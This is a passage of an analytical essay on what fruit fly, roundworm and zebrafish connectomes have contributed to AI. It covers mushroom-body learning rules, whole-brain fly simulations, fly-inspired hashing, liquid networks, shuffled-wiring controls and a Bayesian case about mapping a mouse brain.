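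Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory raises a different objection. He finds that the more closely a model has to follow the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match behaviour, and he worries that exact copies will miss the general principles. This probably matters to anyone looking for AI design ideas, because they need those general principles. Cowley built his own model of the optic lobe before the full map existed. His group silenced sets of neurons in male flies, recorded how their courtship changed, and trained a network to show the same changes when the matching units were removed. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions.

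Researchers now use the maps mostly to decide which experiments to run. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) identifies six cell types whose connections suggest that they detect the orientation of edges, and offers this as a prediction to test. *Connectomics 2.0* quotes Sebastian Seung, a leader of the project that mapped the female brain, as saying that a map spares people months or years of chasing dead ends. The Transmitter's *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action* (2026) likewise presents a new map of the route from taste to feeding as a source of hypotheses. The Transmitter's *New imaging combo uncovers expanded threat-processing network* (2026) reports that researchers combined electron microscopy with light-sheet imaging, which quickly scans tissue with a thin plane of light, and found new neurons that respond to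 threats.

The next step may be to map how strongly each neuron influences the others. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring to plan experiments that measure this. Its modelled fly brain divides into small circuits that hardly affect one another, so researchers could study many of them separately. They would have to stimulate the living brain to find out whether it divides in the same way.

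### How the mushroom body learns

Feeding and motion detection are largely innate, so someone looking for a learning rule would turn to the mushroom body, where biologists understand learning unusually well.

Smell signals travel through about 50 types of input channel to the Kenyon cells, about 2,000 on each side of the fly's brain. Each Kenyon cell samples only six or seven inputs, largely at random, and fires only when several are active together. One large neuron on each side inhibits all the Kenyon cells there. As a result, any one smell activates perhaps 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, and different smells activate mostly different ones.

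The Kenyon cells pass their signals to a few dozen output neurons, some of which push the fly to approach the smell and others to avoid it. These connections lie in 15 zones along the Kenyon cells' axons. Each zone has its own output neurons and its own dopamine neurons, so a burst of dopamine can affect a single zone. Some dopamine neurons respond to punishments, such as an electric shock, and others to rewards, such as sugar.

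If dopamine reaches a zone just after a Kenyon cell has fired, the synapse from that cell to the zone's output neuron gets weaker. Synapses from Kenyon cells that stayed silent keep their strength. The dopamine neurons for punishment mostly serve zones whose output neurons favour approach, so a shocked fly becomes less drawn to the smell. Reward mostly weakens synapses onto output neurons that favour avoidance. Dopamine that comes shortly before the smell tends to strengthen the synapses instead.

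The weakening can be written as a formula:

Δw = −η · w · e · p · D

Here *w* is the present strength of the synapse and Δw is the change in it. The trace *e* measures how recently and strongly the Kenyon cell fired, *p* is the activity of the output neuron, *D* is the amount of dopamine in the zone, and *η* sets the speed of learning. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule, after *e*, *p* and *D*. Many theories of learning in other animals need all three. In the fly, *p* can apparently be set to 1, because the synapses still weaken when the output neuron isn't firing.

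In this example, a fly smells odour A and gets a shock. The cell counts are realistic, but the other numbers are invented. Odour A activates 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, which drive one output neuron for approach and one for avoidance. Every synapse starts at a strength of 1, so before the shock each output neuron gets a total input of 100. The two cancel, and the fly is indifferent to the odour.

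The shock releases dopamine in the approach zone, so *D* is 1 there and 0 in the avoidance zone. Suppose the trace *e* has decayed to 0.8 by then, and *η* is 0.5. For each of the 100 active cells,

Δw = −0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = −0.4

and the synapse drops from 1 to 0.6. The next time the fly meets odour A, the approach neuron gets 60 and the avoidance neuron still gets 100. The balance is −40, and the fly turns away. A second shock would take the synapses to 0.36 and the balance to −64.

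Odour B also activates 100 cells, about five of which will by chance also respond to A. B's input to the approach neuron falls from 100 to 98, so the fly's response to B barely changes. It helps that so few cells fire, because if each smell activated half of the Kenyon cells, half of B's cells would also respond to A, and B's input would fall by 20%.

Credit assignment is easy in this circuit because only one layer of synapses learns, and each synapse changes based on two local signals, recent firing in its own cell and the presence of dopamine. The rule above doesn't explain how to assign credit in deep networks, where a synapse near the input can contribute to an error many layers later.

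### What biologists knew before the maps

Most of this account came from genetics, behaviour and electrical recording. In the 1970s Seymour Benzer's laboratory in California trained flies to avoid a smell that came with a shock, then looked for mutants that couldn't learn or remember it. One of the first, *dunce*, and a later mutant, *rutabaga*, have defects in how their cells handle cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule. The enzyme that *rutabaga* flies lack responds most strongly when a signal such as dopamine arrives while the cell is active, so it is a good candidate for the coincidence detector.

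Steven de Belle and Martin Heisenberg showed in 1994 that this learning happens in the mushroom body. They fed newly hatched larvae a drug that kills the cells from which most of the mushroom body grows. The adults could still smell, but they couldn't learn to link a smell with a shock. Later researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons instead of giving a shock, and flies still learned to avoid the smell. By about 2015, researchers had identified the mushroom body's 15 zones, using light microscopes and flies bred to mark single cell types, and had recorded the synapses weakening with electrodes. The first large electron-microscope map of an adult fly's brain came out in 2020.

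The maps filled in the circuit around the rule, including the number of synapses between each Kenyon cell and each output neuron. They showed that the inputs to Kenyon cells are less random than people had thought and that a minority of these cells deal mainly with vision. They also traced many connections from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons. Through these loops, what a fly has already learned could alter the dopamine signal it learns from. Biologists had found some of the loops before but did not know how common they were.

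Researchers worked out the fly's learning rule before they had its wiring diagram, and it seems unlikely that anyone could have got the rule from the diagram alone. The diagram shows dopamine neurons branching among the synapses of a zone, which would look the same whether dopamine weakened those synapses, strengthened them or did something unrelated. It also has no information on timing.

### Flies in simulated bodies and video games

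In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, presented the simulation as the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours, all driven by the brain's own circuits, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Earlier projects had used much smaller nervous systems, such as the roundworm's, or had trained a controller without brain data, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

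Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes a combination of existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and the visual system is Lappalainen's. The body, which has 87 joints, comes from the NeuroMechFly simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain and the brain's activity back to the body.

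Eon largely designed the links between brain and body itself. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon reads a handful of them: two for turning, one for walking forward and one for grooming, plus the motor neuron MN9 for feeding. Its staff picked these based on earlier experiments and set by hand how much their firing rates change the fly's speed or direction. The leg movements come from a separate controller that learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

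Eon calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little effect on what the virtual fly does. Feeding and grooming are the two behaviours that depend most on the wiring, and Shiu and colleagues had already tested both without a body. Eon also says that plasticity and learning are largely missing. The 95% accuracy that Futurism mentions matches the proboscis test on 106 cell types, and doesn't measure how well the virtual fly walks or finds food.

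By the definition of Zanichelli and colleagues, a group that includes Shiu, the feeding circuit could arguably be called an emulation, but the walking could not. They also note that the field has no agreed tests for judging such claims. Vance (2025) reported in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* that Seung has started a similar effort, called Memazing, to build a digital brain.

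Three days after the male fly map came out in September, software engineer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of it to the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 of the eye cells that sense brightness and 811 that sense colour, and the program converts the resulting activity into commands to move, turn or shoot. The developers chose which cells stand for which command, as IlSoftware.it points out, so the game's controls have no direct counterpart in how a fly moves.

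This simulation does include a learning rule. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, when the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto MBON11, an output neuron of the mushroom body. That is about the number of Kenyon cells on both sides of the brain combined. The wiring map doesn't contain this rule; a programmer added it from what biologists had already found.

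The attempt hasn't worked yet. Wormuth warned that there was no evidence of the model learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. A week after the launch, Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reported that the character was still dying after thousands of rounds. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) describes a similar attempt with *Pong* that also produced no learning. The person who tried it explained that a wiring diagram won't automatically work as a circuit for a task it wasn't built for.

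The failure in *Doom* is not surprising, because most Kenyon cells in the mushroom body carry smells and the game supplies only images. Even a perfect copy of the rule would teach the fly to avoid some patterns of input, not to aim. A fairer test would be to give the model two smells, pair one with dopamine, and see whether it comes to prefer the other.

The other game projects tested the wiring even less. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes how Jessica Paquette linked the map to *Super Mario 64* "just for fun", using code written entirely by an AI model, and Mario repeatedly flew into a wall. Evan Smith, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, used the simulated neurons to steer a fly around *Minecraft*, where it has no score to improve.

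## What fly and worm wiring has given AI

Biologists use simulated flies to test what they can learn about flies from a wiring map. AI researchers want methods that work on other problems, such as searching a database or solving chess puzzles. Some have built an algorithm on a principle that biologists had already worked out, while others have loaded a whole wiring map into an artificial network and trained it on a task. The best-known result so far is a search method based on how flies process odors, published three years before the first large electron-microscope map of an adult fly's brain.

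### Searching with smell tags

Computers often have to find the items in a large collection that most resemble a given one, such as the hundred photographs most like a picture of an elephant. Comparing the picture with billions of photographs takes too long. A standard shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing, gives each item a short tag, or hash, so that similar items tend to get similar tags. The computer then compares only the tags.

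Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, showed that the fly's mushroom body tags smells in much the same way. The circuit first evens out a smell's overall strength, so that a faint whiff and a strong one produce similar signals. Each Kenyon cell then adds up the signals from its random handful of input channels. Only the most active 5% of the cells keep firing, and these cells form the smell's tag.

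A made-up version with five channels (a to e) and eight cells is small enough to do by hand. Each cell adds two channels, and the tag is the two most active cells. Smells P and Q are similar and R is different:

P = (6, 1, 3, 0, 5)  Q = (4, 1, 3, 1, 6)  R = (0, 5, 1, 7, 2)

| Cell | Channels it adds | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + c | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | b + d | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | a + e | 11 | 10 | 2 |
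| 4 | c + d | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | b + e | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | c + e | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | a + b | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | d + e | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Tag | two highest | 1, 3 | 3, 6 | 2, 8 |

P and Q share cell 3, but P and R share no cells. A fly that had learned to avoid P would also avoid Q somewhat, but not R.

To compute each sum, conventional hashing multiplies every input by a random number and adds up the results, which takes *d* multiplications and *d* additions for *d* inputs. A fly cell that adds up a tenth of the inputs needs only *d*/10 additions, a twentieth as many operations. Conventional hashing also produces fewer sums than inputs and keeps them all, whereas the fly produces 40 times as many sums as inputs and keeps only the highest ones.

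Dasgupta and colleagues tested these differences one at a time on three collections of 10,000 items, two of images and one of words. They asked each method for the 200 items nearest to a query and scored how well its list matched the true one. Simplifying the sums did not lower the scores. Most of the improvement came from keeping the most active cells. On one image collection, with tags of length four, this scored 32.4%, compared with 17.7% for the equivalent of conventional hashing using the same amount of arithmetic.

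In the most striking comparison, the fly method scored 44.8% on images of handwritten digits and the conventional method scored 16.0%. But the fly method used ten cells per input, or 7,840 in all, when 80 would have matched the conventional method's amount of computation. It therefore did about 98 times as much adding. A Salk Institute sheet, *Brain Inspired Algorithms for Improving Similarity Search* (2018), offers the method to industry as 50–100% more accurate, with a four- to fivefold saving in computing power, and mentions a patent application.

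None of this needed a connectome, because the number of cells, the random sampling and the 5% all came from anatomy and recordings published between 2008 and 2015. Parts of the method already existed in computing, where two earlier kinds of hashing also kept only the winners. Dasgupta and colleagues list similar circuits in the smell cortex of mice and in the cerebellum and hippocampus of rats, so larger brains probably share this principle with the fly.

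### What grew out of fly hashing

Several later methods build on this one. In 2021, Liang and colleagues trained a network with the mushroom body's layout on text, giving each word a sparse tag that reflected the words around it. The network did about as well as the word-vector methods then in use and took less time and memory to train. Large language models, which learn their own representations of words, have since made that comparison less important.

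Fly wiring has also inspired work on continual learning, in which a network must learn new things without overwriting old ones. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha built a two-layer network that represents each input with a small set of active cells, then changes only the connections from those cells to the correct output. As in the fly, few memories share cells, so few interfere with each other. The network beat other brain-inspired methods with the same two-layer form, but this doesn't show how it would compare with the much larger networks people use in practice.

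Engineers have also used fly hashing in specialised tools. The device in *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* spreads 16 sensor readings over 640 cells and keeps the top 32, the same proportions as in the fly. *Using DenseFly algorithm for cell searching on massive scRNA-seq datasets* uses a later variant to find similar cells in gene-expression data. Large search systems still mostly rely on other techniques, such as graphs that link each item to its near neighbours.

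### Liquid networks

The roundworm's contribution has gone further commercially. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues started from the *C. elegans* connectome, using the circuit that makes the worm back away when someone taps its dish. They kept the wiring, searched for new connection strengths, and used the circuit for other control tasks, including parking a small rover. They reported in 2020 that it matched and sometimes beat standard networks, with 77% fewer connections.

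Their next design, also from 2020, kept much less of the worm's wiring. Nineteen control neurons with 253 synapses steered a car along its lane, using features that an ordinary image network had extracted from camera images. The neurons were arranged in four groups, as in the worm (sensory, inter-, command and motor neurons), but a random procedure chose the individual connections within that layout.

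Liquid time-constant networks, which the group presented at a conference in 2021, copy the behaviour of a cell and not a circuit. Each unit follows the equation

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

where *x* is the unit's state, τ is its basic time constant (how slowly it responds), *A* is a fixed value, and *f* is a learned function of the input and the current state. The equation loosely follows how synapses act on worm neurons, most of which don't fire spikes. An open synapse pulls the cell towards *A* and also makes it respond faster. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf), so a unit with τ = 1 second responds over 1 second when *f* is 0 and over 0.2 seconds when *f* is 4. "Liquid" refers to this changing speed. The networks did 5% to 70% better than other recurrent networks on four of seven time-series tasks and about the same on the rest.

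Hasani, Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 to build on this work. The company's LFM2 language models, which it began to release in July 2025, are small enough to run on phones and laptops. They have 16 blocks. Ten are short convolutions, which each combine a few neighbouring words, and six use attention, the main mechanism in transformers. The only part of the original idea that remains is the gate, a value computed from the input that scales the signal passing through. Recurrent networks already used gates in the 1990s, and nothing in the LFM2 design depends on how a worm's neurons connect.

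### The larva's map and designs AI already had

In 2023 biologists finished the first complete map of an insect's brain, the 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses of a six-hour-old fruit fly larva. The Transmitter's *Wiring map reveals how larval fruit fly brain converts sensory signals* emphasises the brain's feedback loops and layered pathways. Michael Winding, who led the analysis, said the larva also has "shortcuts" between circuits that somewhat resemble those in leading AI systems, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*.

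AI already had both skip connections and loops before the fly larva's brain was mapped. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, became standard in image networks after 2015 and are in every transformer. Networks with loops are decades old. The larva is some evidence that these are good designs, since evolution arrived at them too. If the map had come out in 2010, it might have given someone the idea of skip connections, but it would also have shown hundreds of other features, with no way to tell which one was worth copying.

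### Where the tenfold claim comes from

In June 2026, reports on the launch of the company Flourish repeated a claim that a network based on a fly's brain was about ten times as efficient as a transformer. The source is very probably *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which describes its fly network as "nearly 10x better than any size transformer". Co-author Joshua Vogelstein also worked on the fly larva's wiring map.

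Yu and colleagues built a network to solve chess puzzles, using the fly larva's wiring as its fixed core. The core had about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, with connection strengths taken from the wiring map. They trained only the parts that feed chess positions in and read answers out. After training on 10,000 games, the network found the entire correct sequence of moves for 59% of the puzzles.

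The baseline came from ChessBench, a dataset that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) released with *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had trained transformers of several sizes on 10,000 games as part of a study of scale. The tenfold gap implies that these transformers solved about 6% of the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues explain that models with seven million or more parameters overfit on that few games, fitting them too closely to do well on new positions.

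"Efficient" here refers to how much a network learns from a small dataset. Yu and colleagues did not measure energy or computing time. The claim also holds only for small datasets. With 100 times as many games, their network improved from 59% to 63%. On the full ten million games, a transformer with nine million parameters reached 88.9% and one with 270 million reached 95.4%.

The fly network's input also included information about the rules of chess. Yu and colleagues gave it each position as a graph whose links marked the possible moves and showed which were captures or defences. The transformers got a string of 77 characters and had to learn the rest. That difference alone could account for much of the gap. Attaching the same input stage to a network not based on a fly brain would test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing so for chess, nor do they report a run with shuffled wiring.

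A larger version with about two million parameters reportedly scored 91.7%, better than the nine-million-parameter transformer. But it looked six moves ahead before choosing, while the transformer did not search. Without search, the larger version still outscored a transformer of its own size.

On images the differences were smaller. The fly core reached 98% on handwritten digits and 58% on a set of small colour photographs, against 97% and 52% for a network whose middle layer was random and frozen. When the researchers enlarged the core to as much as five times its size, using artificial neurons that matched only the broad statistics of the larva's wiring, the score on the photographs kept rising. Size seems to have helped there, even though the added wiring was not copied from a real fly.

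### Shuffled wiring as a control

To credit the wiring for a result, researchers need to compare the real wiring with a shuffled version in which every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs. They usually make one by picking two connections, say A to B and C to D, and swapping their ends so that A connects to D and C to B. After millions of swaps, almost none of the original connections are left. A completely random graph is a weaker control because it also removes the fly's highly connected neurons, which could affect learning on their own.

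A network that beats its shuffled version may still perform poorly. AI developers would want it if it also beat a standard network of the same size, tuned with equal care.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, more or less made both comparisons. Their controller, FlyGM, uses the adult female's wiring to move a simulated fly body. Signals from the body enter at the sensory neurons, pass along the mapped connections, and come out at the neurons that lead to the muscles. Connection strengths stay fixed at the synapse counts, with a plus or minus sign set by the transmitter, and training adjusts how each neuron responds. The network first learned to imitate a standard controller that could already walk and fly, then improved by trial and error.

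The team measured how far the body strayed from its intended heading.

| Controller | Straight walk, 2 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring (FlyGM) | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Shuffled, same connections per neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Completely random graph | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Standard network with more parameters | 6.8° | 13.9° |

Every connection in the shuffled and random graphs had the same strength, so they lacked the fly's synapse counts as well as its wiring. Jin and colleagues therefore also tested the fly's wiring with equal strengths, and it still performed better. They trained all the networks the same way but did not tune each one separately, so FlyGM clearly passes the first test but only partly passes the second. It also takes longer per step and needs more memory than a standard controller. Its task was to move a fly's body, where a fly's wiring should have the greatest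 advantage.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, tested the fly's wiring on tasks that flies don't face. They kept the male fly's pattern of 25.6 million connections, discarded the synapse counts and signs, and trained one strength per connection. On sums with answers up to 100, the network got 92.8% of unseen problems right, while versions with shuffled wiring averaged 67.9%. In a second task, the network received signals on a fly's legs and had to match them to sentences from a 100-word vocabulary. It scored 61.6%, compared with 44.2% for the shuffled versions and 16.7% for guessing. In one setup, none of 20 shuffled networks performed as well as the real one.

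The comparison with a standard network was much weaker. A dense network with about the same number of trainable connections scored 8.7% on the sentence task, worse than guessing. A model that ignores the leg signals scores zero on this test, so the dense network had probably failed to learn to use them. It used the same training settings as the fly network, and better settings might well have fixed the problem.

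Cho and colleagues also found that their shuffling had removed most two-way connections. In the real map, 30% of connections have another running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the shuffled maps. Signals from the senses also took about twice as many steps to reach the output neurons in the real map as in the shuffled ones. If two-way connections explain the advantage, a designer could add them to any network without copying a fly. The researchers suggest next testing shuffles that preserve such features.

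### Advantages that shrink or disappear

Other groups tested the fly's visual system and found less benefit from its wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared the motion-detection wiring that Lappalainen and colleagues had modelled with a random graph. When both networks started from the same untrained settings, the random graph did very slightly better. In an earlier comparison, the fly wiring had the lower error after five training steps, 0.514 against 0.698, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the fly's wiring.

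A shuffled graph with the same number of connections per neuron also performed about the same as the real wiring, but that comparison is weak. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a graph of 1.5 million connections, which would leave roughly 70% of them in place, whereas Cho and colleagues swapped until fewer than 1% remained. The completely random graph is therefore better evidence. Dhiman also stopped after ten training steps and so could have missed an advantage that appeared later.

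In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) found that the fly's real wiring beat shuffled versions only when the shuffling kept the lengths of its connections. They joined the female fly's wiring map to a model of its eye and trained the combined model to tell colours apart, tell circles from stars, and judge which colour had more dots. All versions could tell the colours apart. At telling circles from stars, the real wiring scored 64%, and a version that connected neurons without regard to distance scored 70%.

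The freer version used more cable, but it still did better on shapes and dots after the team removed connections until its total cable length matched the fly's. The fly's wiring is good for a brain in which most connections have to be short. A software network doesn't need short connections, because a link between two distant neurons takes as much computation as one between neighbours.

Older and smaller studies point the same way. A group that put fly wiring into a simple forecasting network had seen better and steadier predictions, but *Using Connectome Features to Constrain Echo State Networks* (2022) explains that they could not tell whether the whole wiring or a few of its features caused the improvement. Cho and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which random structures did about as well as biological ones, and a 2026 comparison in which small pieces of the fly's map were no more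 accurate than random networks but coped better with losing neurons. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tests whether fly wiring is a better starting point for simulated evolution, and finds that the answer depends on how connections near the senses and muscles are treated when the wiring is shuffled for comparison.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) is the most direct attempt at a usable product. It turns the layout of the fly's visual system into an image-recognition design and tests it on standard benchmarks, including ImageNet, and on medical images. The design needs more arithmetic than ResNet18, a small image network from 2015.

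| Method | What it copied | Connectome needed? | Beats a shuffle? | Beats a tuned standard method? | Use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly hashing | Random sums, keep the highest | No | Random by design | Beat basic hashing in 2017 | Specialised tools |
| Liquid networks | A worm circuit, later a cell's behaviour | Only for the early circuit | Current models have no worm wiring | Mixed | Commercial language models |
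| Larva network for chess | Whole larval brain | Yes | No test reported | Only with little data | Research |
| FlyGM | Whole adult brain | Yes | Yes | Beat one with the same training | Research |
| Sums and sentences | Male brain and nerve cord | Yes | Yes | No fair test | Research |
| Shapes and dots | Adult brain and eye | Yes | Only if lengths are kept | No test reported | Research |

### How tuning can favour the real wiring

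Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that modellers often adjust the parameters a connectome doesn't specify until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. This favours the real wiring even when the two are equally good.

Liu derives the size of the false advantage for a simple case, in which modellers keep only the settings where the real wiring scores well:

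false advantage = σ · (1 − ρ) · λ

σ is how much scores vary from one setting to another, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ is how far the average score of the kept settings lies above the overall average, in units of σ. Suppose σ is 0.1, ρ is 0.5, and a modeller keeps the best fifth of the settings, which makes λ 1.4. The real wiring then appears better by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.07, or seven percentage points, although it is no better.

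One remedy is to tune each wiring separately. Liu also tried a stricter one, which allows only settings that agree with measurements from living flies. In a model of the mushroom body that had to learn 60 smells in a row, the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons scored 0.09 higher than shuffled ones, whether the two wirings shared settings or were tuned separately. With only realistic settings allowed, the real connections scored 0.09 lower.

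The result depended on one unmeasured number, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a type called α′β′. Imaging suggests about 44%. At that value, the model with the real wiring fails to learn at all. Since real flies do learn, the model must be missing something, and neither the win nor the loss is good evidence about the wiring.

Two findings held up in every comparison Liu made. Accuracy fell by between 0.22 and 0.40 when the wiring no longer kept the dopamine neurons for reward separate from those for punishment, and the ring of neurons that tracks which way a fly is facing could hold a steady heading only with its real layout. But shuffling the connections that carry smell signals to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99% of the settings. Dasgupta and colleagues had chosen those connections at random in 2017, and the fly's real connections seem to be no better, at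 least for this kind of learning.

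## What the fly record implies for a mouse map

RussellThor reasoned that the fly's connectome had done little for AI, so the missing insight must be in a bigger brain. But there are other ways to explain the fly's record. Here are four hypotheses about the insight, which for RussellThor is a learning rule:

- A: Mammals have the insight and flies don't, and a map of a mammal's brain would show it.
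- B: No static map would show it, whichever animal the map came from.
- C: Flies and mammals both have it, and a map of either would show it.
- D: AI doesn't need any such insight.

RussellThor's argument assumes A. If C is true, the insight is already in the published fly maps and nobody has noticed it.

### Updating on the fly

Suppose each hypothesis starts with a 25% chance of being true. The fly map has led to no major AI advance so far. If A, B or D is true, it could not have produced one, so the probability of seeing none is 1. If C is true, the insight was there to find, but researchers have had the whole brain only since October 2024 and could easily have missed it, so the probability of seeing none might be 0.5.

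Multiplying each 25% by its chance gives 25, 25, 12.5 and 25. These add up to 87.5, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the fly's record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only mammals have it | 25% | 1 | 29% |
| B: no map would show it | 25% | 1 | 29% |
| C: flies have it too | 25% | 0.5 | 14% |
| D: AI doesn't need it | 25% | 1 | 29% |
| A mouse map would show it (A or C) | 50% | | 43% |

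A's share of that last row rises from a half to two thirds. So people who are sure that some map will work now have more reason to prefer a mouse map to a fly map. Everyone else has less reason to expect much from a mouse map, because the fly's record fits B and D just as well as it fits A.

The fly record lowers the probability of C and raises the other three equally, which moves A from 25% to 29%. Even if the record had ruled out C completely, A would have risen only to 33%. If C is true, a mouse map would show the insight, but nobody would need it because the fly map is already finished. The case for paying for a mouse map therefore depends on A.

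All these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on some of them much more than on others.

| What changes | A | B | C | D | Mouse map would show it | A's share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as above) | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% | 43% | 67% |
| The chance under C is 0.1 | 32% | 32% | 3% | 32% | 35% | 91% |
| The chance under C is 0.9 | 26% | 26% | 23% | 26% | 49% | 53% |
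| A starts at 55%, the rest at 15% each | 59% | 16% | 8% | 16% | 68% | 88% |
| AI's recent progress counts as evidence for D | 22% | 22% | 11% | 44% | 33% | 67% |

The result depends mostly on the starting probabilities. Someone who began with A at 55% would have given a mouse map a 70% chance of showing the insight, and would now give it 68%. RussellThor could accept the whole calculation and hardly change his mind, but his confidence would then come from his other premises rather than from the fly.

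The last row adds a second piece of evidence, the fast progress of AI since 2024 with almost no help from neuroscience. If that progress was twice as likely under D as under the other hypotheses, D becomes the most likely hypothesis and the mouse map's chance drops to a third. This changes the estimate more than the fly's record does, and the true ratio may be higher than two.

The 0.5 for C is probably too harsh on the fly. It would be right if people had an even chance of spotting a useful idea within about two years of getting a complete map. The count could also start in 2020, when, according to Januszewski and Jain, their team and its partners released a checked map of half a fly's brain with 25,000 neurons. Six years without a breakthrough is stronger evidence than two. But if an even chance takes 20 years, which is closer to the history of convolutional networks, the chance of no advance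 so far is 0.93 counting from 2024 and 0.81 counting from 2020. The fly's record would then be very weak evidence about where the insight is.

### Whether maps reveal anything about learning

Other evidence also supports Hypothesis B. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm since 1986, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet fully emulated the animal. In 2023 a team switched on the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses.

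Maps also seem more useful for confirming ideas than for finding new ones. According to the 2026 review *Connectomes*, fly maps have produced some surprises in vision, but for the other senses they have more often completed circuits whose general plan biologists already expected. For example, they confirmed that the neurons behind head grooming follow the layout of the head. This suggests that reading a map is unlikely to reveal an unknown learning rule.

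The best evidence against B comes from the map of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. The fish senses its surroundings with electric pulses that also interfere with the signals it wants to detect, and the mapped circuit learns to predict and cancel this interference. Researchers already knew that some cells in the circuit change their connections quickly and others slowly, but not why it needed both. The map showed that the circuit always pairs a fast cell with a slow one (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, 2026). The fast cells learn quickly but also pick up random noise, and the slow cells keep the prediction stable.

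So a static map helped to explain how an animal learns, which rules out the strongest form of B. But the map showed only the pairing, and the researchers needed decades of earlier experiments to know which cells were fast. It is less clear whether the pairing would help AI. The fish's circuit keeps learning throughout life, so it could be a model for continual learning, but AI researchers have combined fast-changing and slow-changing connections since the 1980s.

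The team studied a fish partly for its size. According to the abstract of *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, sensory predictions lack a mechanistic explanation because the relevant brain regions in mammals are so large and complex. B could still be true of the mouse's cortex, where nobody has an equally good account of how the cells learn.

### The zebrafish as a test

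Experiments on zebrafish larvae could test these hypotheses sooner and more cheaply than experiments on mice. The larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record activity in almost the whole brain. According to *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), no other vertebrate currently allows whole-brain recording at the level of single cells. In mice, the best recordings cover about 1% of the neurons.

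Lueckmann and colleagues fixed a six-day-old fish larva's head in place, left its tail free, and showed it moving patterns for about two hours. They recorded 71,721 neurons during the session, imaging the brain every 0.9 seconds. In one part, stripes drifted forward beneath the fish, and it swam as if against a current. The researchers varied how much each burst of swimming moved the stripes, and the fish adjusted its effort to match, which is a simple kind of learning.

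They then sliced the same brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. In 2026, Google, Harvard and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia finished turning the images into a draft connectome of about 140,000 neurons. Google Research's *Open datasets* describes the draft as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, but Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* says it is not yet complete and puts the proofreading at about 35 person-years.

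The easiest test is whether the wiring helps predict the activity. Lueckmann and colleagues gave several computer models either four or 256 frames of recorded activity and had them predict the next half-minute. Most of the models did better than simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron would stay at its recent average, but they left a lot of room for improvement. Some seemed to make little use of the other neurons' activity, and none had the wiring, which shows which other neurons matter.

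Researchers could now add the wiring, along with a shuffled version as a control. Suppose the real wiring makes no difference, and this result is twice as likely under B as under each of the other three. B would then rise from 29% to 44%, and the chance that a mouse map would show the insight would fall from 43% to 33%. If instead the map explains how the fish learns, and that result is half as likely under B as under each of the others, the mouse map's chance would rise from 43% to 50%.

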